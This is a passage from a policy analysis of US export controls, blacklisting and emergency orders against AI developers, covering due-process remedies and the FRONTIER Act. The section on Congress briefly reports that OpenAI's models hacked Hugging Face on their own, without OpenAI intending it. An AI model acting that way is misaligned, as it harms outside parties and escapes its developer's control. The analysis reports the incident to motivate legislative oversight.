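| **Exit** | No. Its summary provides for adding countries but not for removing them | No. Talks ended it, with no criteria for its return | No. The DeepSeek order came without a well-publicised condition for lifting it | No. Outside lawyers have proposed conditions, but officials have not adopted any |
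| **Interest** | Partly. The authors collect no money, but want to keep America's lead | Partly. Commerce collected no money but obtained commitments from a firm the government was fighting in court | Mostly. Agencies are protecting their own data, though American sellers benefit | No. The accusers are competitors and supply much of the evidence |

The bans on government use do best on these tests, largely because they leave everyone else free to use the product. The Fable order does badly, even though it took an American company's best product off the market and so is the least protectionist of the four. A hasty safety measure can therefore fail the same tests as a disguised trade barrier, and a court or legislature would need other evidence to tell them apart.

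None of the four has a clear published condition for ending it. Officials can fairly object that some dangers have no foreseeable end, and that China's armed forces will not stop wanting better AI. But they could publish narrower conditions, such as what Thailand would have to do about smuggling to come off the list of five countries.

### Whether chip controls slow Chinese AI

The evidence that controls have limited China's computing power is fairly strong. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, used satellite images and public documents to estimate the capacity of one of China's largest AI data centres, Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia. They put it at roughly 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, and expect it to stay far behind until at least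 2028. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the site now has the equivalent of 81,000 H100 chips and will have 141,000 in early 2028.

This compares two sites rather than two countries, and Chinese companies may spread their computing over more places. If the estimate of 1 million H100s' worth of foreign cloud computing is right, Chinese companies had rented access to about twelve times as much computing power abroad as Huawei has at Horinger.

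Chip production shows a similar gap. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce roughly 25 times less total computing power than Nvidia, and they blame export controls for blocking the most important ways of catching up. One bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked chips that feed data to an AI processor. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028 as Chinese production grows, but its advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly three times to nine. Multiplying the two 2028 figures gives Nvidia about 99 times as much computing power as Huawei could produce with Chinese memory alone. If Huawei also smuggled in ten times its domestic supply, it would match Nvidia's memory but still produce only about 11% of Nvidia's computing power.

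The gap between models is much smaller. Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models, whose weights can be downloaded, trailed the best closed ones by six to seven months at cybersecurity tasks (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, October 2026). Sebastian Raschka calculated from general benchmark scores that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed models (*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, December 2026). The best American open-weight model was about six months behind, although its developer, Amazon, can buy all the chips it can afford.

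If the computing power behind leading models grew fourfold each year, a developer with 7% of the leader's capacity would be almost two years behind. The actual lag is a fraction of that, so either computing power matters less than the controls' designers assumed or Chinese labs had more of it than their own data centres supply. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter post *AI*, lists three American sources that Chinese labs relied on: smuggled chips, rented chips and the outputs of American models. Parekh, a commentator, forecasts that the American lead will stretch to nine months now that Washington and the American labs have moved against all three. If Chinese labs keep pace through 2027 without those sources, the case for chip controls will look much weaker.

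A second complication is that China isn't buying all the chips it could. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a "paucity of orders" for the H200, the best chip Nvidia may sell there under licence, and attributed it to China's effort to build its own chips (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). An analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, had warned that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029. Sales have come nowhere near creating that problem, but this seems to be due more to Beijing's choices than to Washington's licences.

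### How listed companies respond

Huawei is the best-known case. The Commerce Department put it on the Entity List in 2019 and cut off its access to many foreign-made chips the next year. Huawei's revenue fell by almost 29% in 2021, but it held research spending at about 142 billion yuan, so research rose from 16% to 22% of revenue. By 2024 its revenue had nearly recovered. Parekh relays a New York Times report that the company is now central to China's AI effort. A huge home market and a friendly government helped Huawei survive, and the restrictions gave it a stronger reason to replace American suppliers.

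Few listed companies have those advantages. In the World Bank working paper *Technological Decoupling?*, Yang Cao and colleagues (2024) found that American restrictions reduced the number and quality of affected Chinese firms' patents, mainly because the firms lost collaborators in the United States. Patents are an imperfect measure of progress, and a company that fears further restrictions may keep its best work secret. Still, the finding is evidence against the idea that blacklisting usually makes a company more inventive.

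Export restrictions also hurt American suppliers. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, a 2024 staff report from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York by Matteo Crosignani and colleagues, found that when the government restricted sales to a supplier's Chinese customers, the supplier became more likely to drop Chinese customers, including some that were not listed. The affected suppliers did not find new partners at home or in friendly countries to replace them, and together they lost about $130 billion in market value. The listings did a poor job of protecting these suppliers, if that was their aim. The likely beneficiaries are the listed companies' competitors, which in AI include American labs.

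Epoch AI finds that Chinese developers can also train on domestic chips at extra cost. It expects them to keep preferring Western chips for the next few years because the software for Chinese ones is unreliable and poorly documented.

### What these figures leave out about safety

All of this evidence concerns speed and capacity. It does not show whether Chinese models are becoming safer, whether fewer people are being harmed, or whether developers test their models for dangerous abilities. A lab with less computing power might cut that testing first.

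A delay also only postpones attacks unless defenders use the time to find and repair the flaws that a model could exploit. If open models trail by six or seven months in cybersecurity, then in about half a year anyone will be able to download a model with an ability that a closed lab guards behind filters today, and users will be able to remove its safeguards. Anthropic's Project Glasswing is an attempt to make those repairs in time.

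Chip controls also affect training much more than use. A hacking group that downloads a finished model needs far fewer chips to run it than the 760 that the November rule allows without a licence. The figures are therefore more relevant to the danger of a rival state building the most capable systems than to that of criminals misusing existing ones.

### The case that a lead makes everyone safer

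Defenders of the controls can argue that strategic and safety aims are the same in practice. Training the most capable models takes enormous numbers of chips, very few companies can make them, and officials can count them because they are physical objects. This makes chips easier to control than anything else in AI. A government that wants to limit who builds dangerous systems would therefore start with chips even if it had no commercial interest.

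A technological lead can also give a lab time to make its models safer. Suppose an American lab discovers that its new model helps people make biological weapons and needs three months to fix it. If a rival is one month behind, the lab's executives know that waiting will lose them the market and may leave the world with the rival's version anyway. With a year's lead, they can fix the model first. Bessent made a related point in November when he called a technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

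On this view, favouring companies that American regulators have authority over is part of the safety measure. The government can send Anthropic a letter and have a model offline the same evening, as it did in June, but it has no such power over Moonshot.

The safety argument for restricting foreign developers depends on someone using the lead for safety work. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others compete with one another as well as with China, so slowing Moonshot does little to let them slow down. Unless a government requires safety work or the leading labs agree to do it, most of the time gained will go into building the next model. The argument would be much more convincing if officials who restrict foreign chips also required American developers to pass safety tests, which are currently voluntary.

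### The case that controls make things worse

Critics can answer that export controls create the competitor they are meant to stop. A Chinese lab that can buy Nvidia chips has little reason to put up with Huawei's software. Once Washington cuts the lab off, it becomes a guaranteed customer for Huawei, and its engineers fix the software for everyone else. The controls stop working when Chinese chips are good enough, and by then the United States has lost its sales and leverage.

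They may also make Chinese AI harder to monitor. When Moonshot trains a model on rented chips in Malaysia, the data centre's operator knows who the customer is and roughly how much computing it uses, and can cut it off. Nobody outside China can see into a cluster of Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia. If the two countries ever agree to limit the training of dangerous models, each will need a way to check on the other, and shared suppliers would have made that easier.

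The damage to cooperation could be worse than the loss of information. A Chinese official who believes that Americans use "safety" as a pretext for holding China back will treat proposals for joint testing as a trap, and statements like Moolenaar's do nothing to change that belief. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported that after the November rule, China's commerce ministry accused Washington of departing from the two presidents' consensus and threatened countermeasures. In CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), analysts said the curbs would test an already fragile détente. Beijing has broken off security talks over unrelated grievances before, suspending nuclear arms control discussions in July 2024 because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

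Recent events don't support the strongest version of this claim, because cooperation has continued under the controls. In September 2026, with the main chip controls in force, the US and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In November, three days after the new chip rule was filed, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. But both agreements required little of either side, and neither, as reported, requires anyone to test a model or delay its release. Agreements with those requirements would need much more trust.

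The prediction that controls speed up China's chip industry is harder to judge, because nobody can observe what would have happened without them. China was already spending heavily on domestic chips before 2019. Epoch AI's forecasts suggest that the controls will keep Huawei well behind Nvidia until at least 2028. Huawei's main long-term answer is to stack layers of circuits, and Epoch AI does not expect the first Huawei AI chip built that way until 2030. The delay therefore matters a lot if the most dangerous AI systems arrive within a few years, but if they arrive in the late 2030s, a strong Chinese chip industry with no American suppliers may matter more.

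## Ways to make these instruments correctable

Sanctions lawyers dealt with wrong listings long before AI companies did. Their best-known case concerns Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman whom a UN Security Council committee put on its al-Qaida list in October 2001. The European Union then froze his assets. Nobody gave him the evidence, and at first he could ask for removal only through a government.

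### Reasons first, then proof

The European Court of Justice (2008) ruled that the EU had to respect Kadi's right to be heard even though it was carrying out a UN decision. The judges accepted that a first freeze can come without warning, but officials must give their reasons at the time or as soon as possible afterwards, so that the target can answer them and a court can check them. The court cancelled the freeze on Kadi but left it in force for three months so officials could fix the procedure, according to Diritti Comparati's *Kadi II, or the happy ending of K's trial*. The UN committee released a summary of its reasons, Kadi replied, and the European Commission froze his assets again that November.

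The Commission lost again in July 2013. The case note *Commission v. Kadi* explains that most of its reasons were now detailed enough for Kadi to answer, but it produced no evidence for them when he challenged them. The Court of Justice of the European Union (2013) put the burden of proof on officials, who must substantiate at least one reason that would justify the listing by itself.

This rule barely slows officials, since they can give their reasons after the freeze. Its record is mixed. Kadi won twice in court, but his assets stayed frozen for about eleven years, until the UN committee removed him from its list in October 2012. European officials who lose such a case can list the same party again with a better-supported case. In the United States, a federal judge upheld the Treasury's separate freeze in 2012 under the usual deferential review, and the Treasury lifted it only in 2014.

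If the Kadi rule applied to the US export blacklist, suppliers would still have had to stop shipping to Zhipu on the day of its listing. But the Commerce Department would have had to send Zhipu the facts behind its one-sentence notice and prove at least one of them to a judge.

### The UN Ombudsperson

The Security Council created an Ombudsperson for the al-Qaida list in December 2009, partly in response to cases like Kadi's. The Ombudsperson collects information from governments, interviews the petitioner and sends the committee a report recommending whether to remove the name. If the report recommends removal, the name comes off after 60 days unless all the committee's members agree to keep it or one of them takes the matter to the full Council. By contrast, a company stays on the American export blacklist unless every agency agrees to remove it.

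The United Nations' *Report of the Office of the Ombudsperson* (2024) counts 111 accepted petitions by September 2024. Of the 102 that completed the process, the committee granted 71 and refused 31. The successful petitions took 66 people and 28 organisations off the list. People with good cases are more likely to apply, and the Ombudsperson asks whether there is a sufficient basis for the listing today, not whether the original decision was right, so the 70% success rate does not mean that 70% of listings were mistakes.

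The process is slow. Yassine Chekkouri's petition reached the committee in June 2023, and he came off the list 14 months later. Another petitioner waited about 13 months for a refusal. Much of that time is spent gathering information from governments, and in the two cases completed during the report's six-month period, seven governments never replied. The office has 22 agreements or arrangements for seeing classified material, but it still has to request the material.

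The Ombudsperson, Richard Malanjum, also complained that the office lacked full autonomy from the UN Secretariat, which administers it, and that the UN's cash shortage was interfering with travel to interview petitioners. Nobody had filed a new petition in those six months, which he attributed partly to listed people not knowing the office exists. The Security Council did accept several of his proposals. Since 2024, petitioners have received a redacted copy of the full report instead of a summary, and governments that supplied information see the report as soon as it goes to the committee. The office's mandate runs until June 2027, according to Security Council Report's *S/RES/2734*, and covers only this one list.

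### Answering evidence that nobody may show you

Officials can often describe an accusation without revealing how they learned of it. They might tell a chip distributor that they believe it sent a certain kind of server to a certain customer in spring 2025. The distributor can then produce its shipping records, while the informant or the intercepted call stays secret. A summary like this takes officials a few days to write. This doesn't work when the accusation would identify the source, for example when it concerns a meeting that only three people attended.

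Britain addresses that problem with special advocates, lawyers with security clearance who see the secret file and argue against the government in closed hearings. It introduced them in 1997 for deportation cases. Once advocates have read the file, they need permission to speak with the client, which makes it hard to find out whether the client has an innocent explanation. The European Court of Human Rights held in 2009 that detained terrorism suspects must therefore know enough about the accusations to give their advocate useful instructions.

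The case of Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank, resembles those of today's AI companies. In October 2009 the British Treasury barred the country's financial firms from dealing with the bank, saying it had helped finance Iran's nuclear programme. The Supreme Court struck down the ban in June 2013 because the Treasury had not given the bank a chance to respond and could not explain why it had singled out one Iranian bank. The court had held a closed hearing to examine secret material, but the judges concluded that the hearing had been unnecessary, which suggests that governments sometimes overestimate how much their cases depend on secrets.

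American judges already let lawyers with security clearances see classified evidence in cases about detainees at Guantánamo Bay. An American AI lab would be a simpler case. Anthropic had a Top Secret facility clearance when the Pentagon excluded it, so the Pentagon could have shown classified evidence to the company's own cleared staff. DeepSeek would need an outside lawyer, and would have to trust one whom the US government had vetted.

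### Expiry, criteria and the default vote

Old listings also stay in force even if nobody decides to keep them. An expiry date fixes this by ending a measure unless officials renew it. American experience with emergency powers is discouraging, however. A national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, but renewal takes only a short notice, and presidents have renewed the 1979 emergency over Iran for more than four decades.

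Expiry dates have more effect when renewal is difficult. The EU's listings over the war in Ukraine have run for six months at a time, and every member state must agree to renew them. Officials have removed names during these renewals. But in March 2025 several people came off the list after Hungary threatened to block renewal of the whole list, so the deadline gave one government bargaining power.

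A company's chance of getting off the export blacklist depends heavily on who has to win the vote. In the earlier example, four agencies vote independently, each with an 80% chance of accepting a sound petition. The present rule requires all four to agree, so a wrongly listed company gets off 41% of the time. If its entry expired unless three of the four agencies voted to renew it, the company would need only two votes in its favour and would get off 97% of the time. Dangerous companies would benefit too. If each agency had a 20% chance of wrongly siding with a company that belongs on the list, that company would get off 18% of the time, compared with less than 1% now.

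A rule that removes an entry by majority vote and keeps it on a tie would do better. Under that rule, a sound petition would succeed about 82% of the time and an unsound one about 3% of the time. These figures are only illustrative because real agencies influence one another, but they suggest that Commerce could correct many more mistakes without removing many dangerous companies from the list.

The work would be manageable. With a two-year term, the agencies would review about 1,700 of the list's 3,400 entries each year. At two hours per entry, that would take about two full-time officials in each agency.

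Renewal votes mean more when officials have to state the criteria they are applying. Commerce could publish a condition for removal with each entry, such as an independent audit showing where a distributor's chips ended up. Officials would need a way to verify compliance, since a company might meet the condition only on paper. They would probably resist the change, because published conditions would reduce the flexibility that makes listings useful in trade talks.

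### An accuser who does not decide

US aviation law shows that an independent check can be fast. The Federal Aviation Administration can revoke an airline's operating certificate immediately if it finds an emergency. The airline can then ask the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency, to review that finding. The board must rule on the emergency within five days and decide the whole appeal within 60. The aeroplanes stay on the ground unless the board rejects the emergency finding, so a dangerous airline gains little by appealing. The board is not completely independent, though, as President Trump dismissed one of its members in 2025.

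Copying disputes could go to another existing body, the US International Trade Commission, which can bar imports that infringe patents or depend on stolen trade secrets. The company that says it was copied files a complaint, an administrative law judge hears both sides, and the commissioners decide. The president then has 60 days to disapprove the ban on policy grounds, as President Obama did in 2013 for some older iPhones and iPads. A president who wants to trade away a ban must do so openly, after the commission has settled the facts. Cases usually take about a year and a half, and the loser can appeal to a federal court.

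This procedure would suit complaints about distillation because the commission acts against goods and needs no foreign court to enforce its orders. In 2011 an appeals court let it act on the misuse of trade secrets in China. But in 2015 the same court limited it to physical goods, so Congress would have to extend the commission's powers to cover AI models that arrive over the internet. Even then, an import ban would do little about a model whose weights are already public, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3.

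### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed American proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced in July with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would replace letters to single companies with general duties for developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The largest developers, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending above $10 billion, would have to hire a licensed outside organisation to assess their safety measures.

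The bill would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a present or impending danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Lutnick's order of 12 June 2026 against Fable 5 shows how this would work. If the Secretary had issued it under the bill without notice, the timetable would have been:

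- **12 June:** The order takes effect. It must describe the danger, state the conditions for lifting it and identify any repair that would remove the risk. The Secretary must also explain in writing why there was no time for notice.
- **15 June:** The Secretary's deadline for sending the order to Congress.
- **22 June:** Anthropic's deadline for requesting a hearing, at which the Secretary must show it everything the order relied on and carry the burden of proof.
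- **22 July:** The latest date for a decision after the hearing.
- **27 July:** The order lapses, unless the Secretary has replaced it with a final order based on a full written finding. A final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal requires a new finding.

Anthropic could also have applied at any time to have the order lifted, and the Secretary would have had 14 days to answer. The Secretary "shall" lift an order once its conditions are met, whereas Commerce "may" remove a company from the export blacklist.

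These rules would have corrected most of what was wrong with the Fable order, but they might not have brought Fable 5 back any sooner. Anthropic reached a settlement in 18 days. Under the bill, a developer could dispute the facts at the hearing but generally could not challenge the first order in court until the Secretary issued a final one. That could take up to 45 days, whereas Judge Lin suspended one of the Pentagon's designations of Anthropic within 23. The bill does let a developer go to court sooner to argue that the law itself, or the Secretary's authority under it, is unconstitutional. A lab claiming that an order punished it for its speech would be making a different argument and might have to wait for the final order.

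The Secretary would also be accuser and judge, since the Secretary would pick the hearing officer. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the new official in charge of AI security would be appointed by the Secretary without Senate confirmation, unlike the department's other under secretaries. The outside assessors are a partial remedy. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), an assessor that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must report it to the Secretary within 72 hours. An independent expert could therefore start a case, but the Secretary could start one without any expert. A review by a separate body within five days, as in aviation, would fix this without delaying the first order.

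The bill would make this procedure the only way for any official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Another letter like Lutnick's would be unenforceable if it rested on that ground. An official could still give another reason, such as the danger of foreign military use, and a court would have to decide whether catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the motive. The bill would not change the export blacklist, the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies or the supply-chain laws that the Pentagon used against Anthropic.

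### Congress after the elections

Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsor the FRONTIER Act, which was sent to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). One sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted the committee to take it up in September and add rules on containing models (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). He was concerned about an incident in which OpenAI's models hacked the AI company Hugging Face on their own, without OpenAI intending it.

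A rival bill, introduced in July and also bipartisan, cites the same incident. It would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems it considers capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. LaCasse (2026) reported in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and the Republican leader John Thune were negotiating a safety bill in September. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were meanwhile pressing for a vote on their own bill, Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

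None of this produced a law before the elections. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) attributed the deadlock to a lack of consensus and to Trump's opposition to regulation. In December AI bills were still in committee, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026).

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. Bills that haven't passed by then expire, so the FRONTIER Act's sponsors will have to reintroduce it, and Trump could veto it. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) predicts more congressional oversight and advises companies to check that any voluntary commitments match what they tell Congress and regulators. A committee with the power to demand documents could find out what Anthropic promised in June, or why Commerce held back more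 than 100 approved listings, without new legislation.

### How the EU would fine an AI developer

The EU already has a statute of the kind Congress is debating. Its AI Act sets duties for general-purpose models, with extra ones for the most powerful, and applies them to any developer that offers its model in the EU, whether it is Mistral, OpenAI or Moonshot. The European Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office, and the act gives it a series of steps:

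1. The office can ask a developer for documents, and may first hold a "structured dialogue" with it.
2. If the documents are not enough, or if the act's panel of independent scientists has warned of a serious risk, the office can test the model itself or appoint outside experts to do so.
3. The Commission can require the developer to comply with the act, reduce a risk, or restrict or withdraw the model. The developer can offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.
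4. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and hear its answer. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A developer normally gets at least ten working days to respond before the European Commission restricts its model. In an emergency the Commission can act first, but must then hear the developer as soon as possible and promptly review the decision. The developer can challenge the decision in the EU's courts within two months. The judges can reassess a fine themselves and cancel, reduce or increase it. A decision stays in force during the case unless a judge suspends it.

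Under these rules, Anthropic would have received written reasons and a prompt hearing in June, and its commitments would have been part of a formal decision that a court could interpret. But the Commission investigates, accuses and decides, so a company gets an independent judgment only in court. The Commission also promotes European AI, including by advising public bodies to "buy European", which gives foreign labs some reason to worry about its neutrality.

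The Commission gained the power to fine these developers in August 2026 and does not appear to have used it. Its competition cases suggest how long a dispute over a fine could last. It fined the chipmaker Intel €1.06 billion in 2009 for unfair rebates. Intel got its money back thirteen years later, when a court annulled the fine because the Commission's economic analysis was flawed. A developer forced to withdraw a model could not wait that long, so its protection would depend largely on how readily judges suspend a decision while they review it.

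### Capture, and a Congress that does not act

General rules are also risky because the companies they cover will try to write them. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) argues this about Trump's June order on voluntary model testing. The order tells agencies to design the system with AI developers, mentions no other group, and leaves "trusted partners" undefined. The article predicts that the leading labs will use trusted partner status to keep smaller competitors out, and warns that a mandatory system would make their advantage more permanent. OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal framework in the same week, as Khan (2026) notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

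The FRONTIER Act is partly open to this criticism. Developers would choose their own assessors, who would be immune from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. However, the bill has conflict-of-interest rules, and the Government Accountability Office would report each year on whether assessors remain independent of the industry. The bill's heaviest duties fall only on the largest companies, so it would not directly burden their smaller rivals. But officials could only raise its thresholds, not lower them, so a small lab that learned to build dangerous models cheaply might escape the rules altogether.

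The bill would also stop states from imposing their own rules on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risks. A June draft limited its restriction on state law to three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). The July bill's emergency orders expire after 90 days, but its restriction on state law has no end date. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects to this and to the lack of a channel for whistleblowers.

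The strongest reason for officials to keep using the old instruments is that Congress may never replace them. Froman writes in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* that without a legislative framework the government is left with "ad hoc legal contortions", and that regulatory processes tend to move slowly. A dangerous model could appear before new rules are in place.

Many of the repairs do not need Congress. The rule that all agencies must agree to remove a company is in Commerce's own regulations, and Commerce can change it without public comment. It could also add expiry dates, publish fuller reasons and send a listed company an unclassified summary the day after the listing, when stockpiling is no longer a danger. A later commerce secretary could undo any of this just as easily. Congress can make such changes last by attaching them to the annual defence act, which it has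 passed for more than sixty years in a row. It has already used that act to make the Pentagon publish its reasons for calling a firm a Chinese military company.
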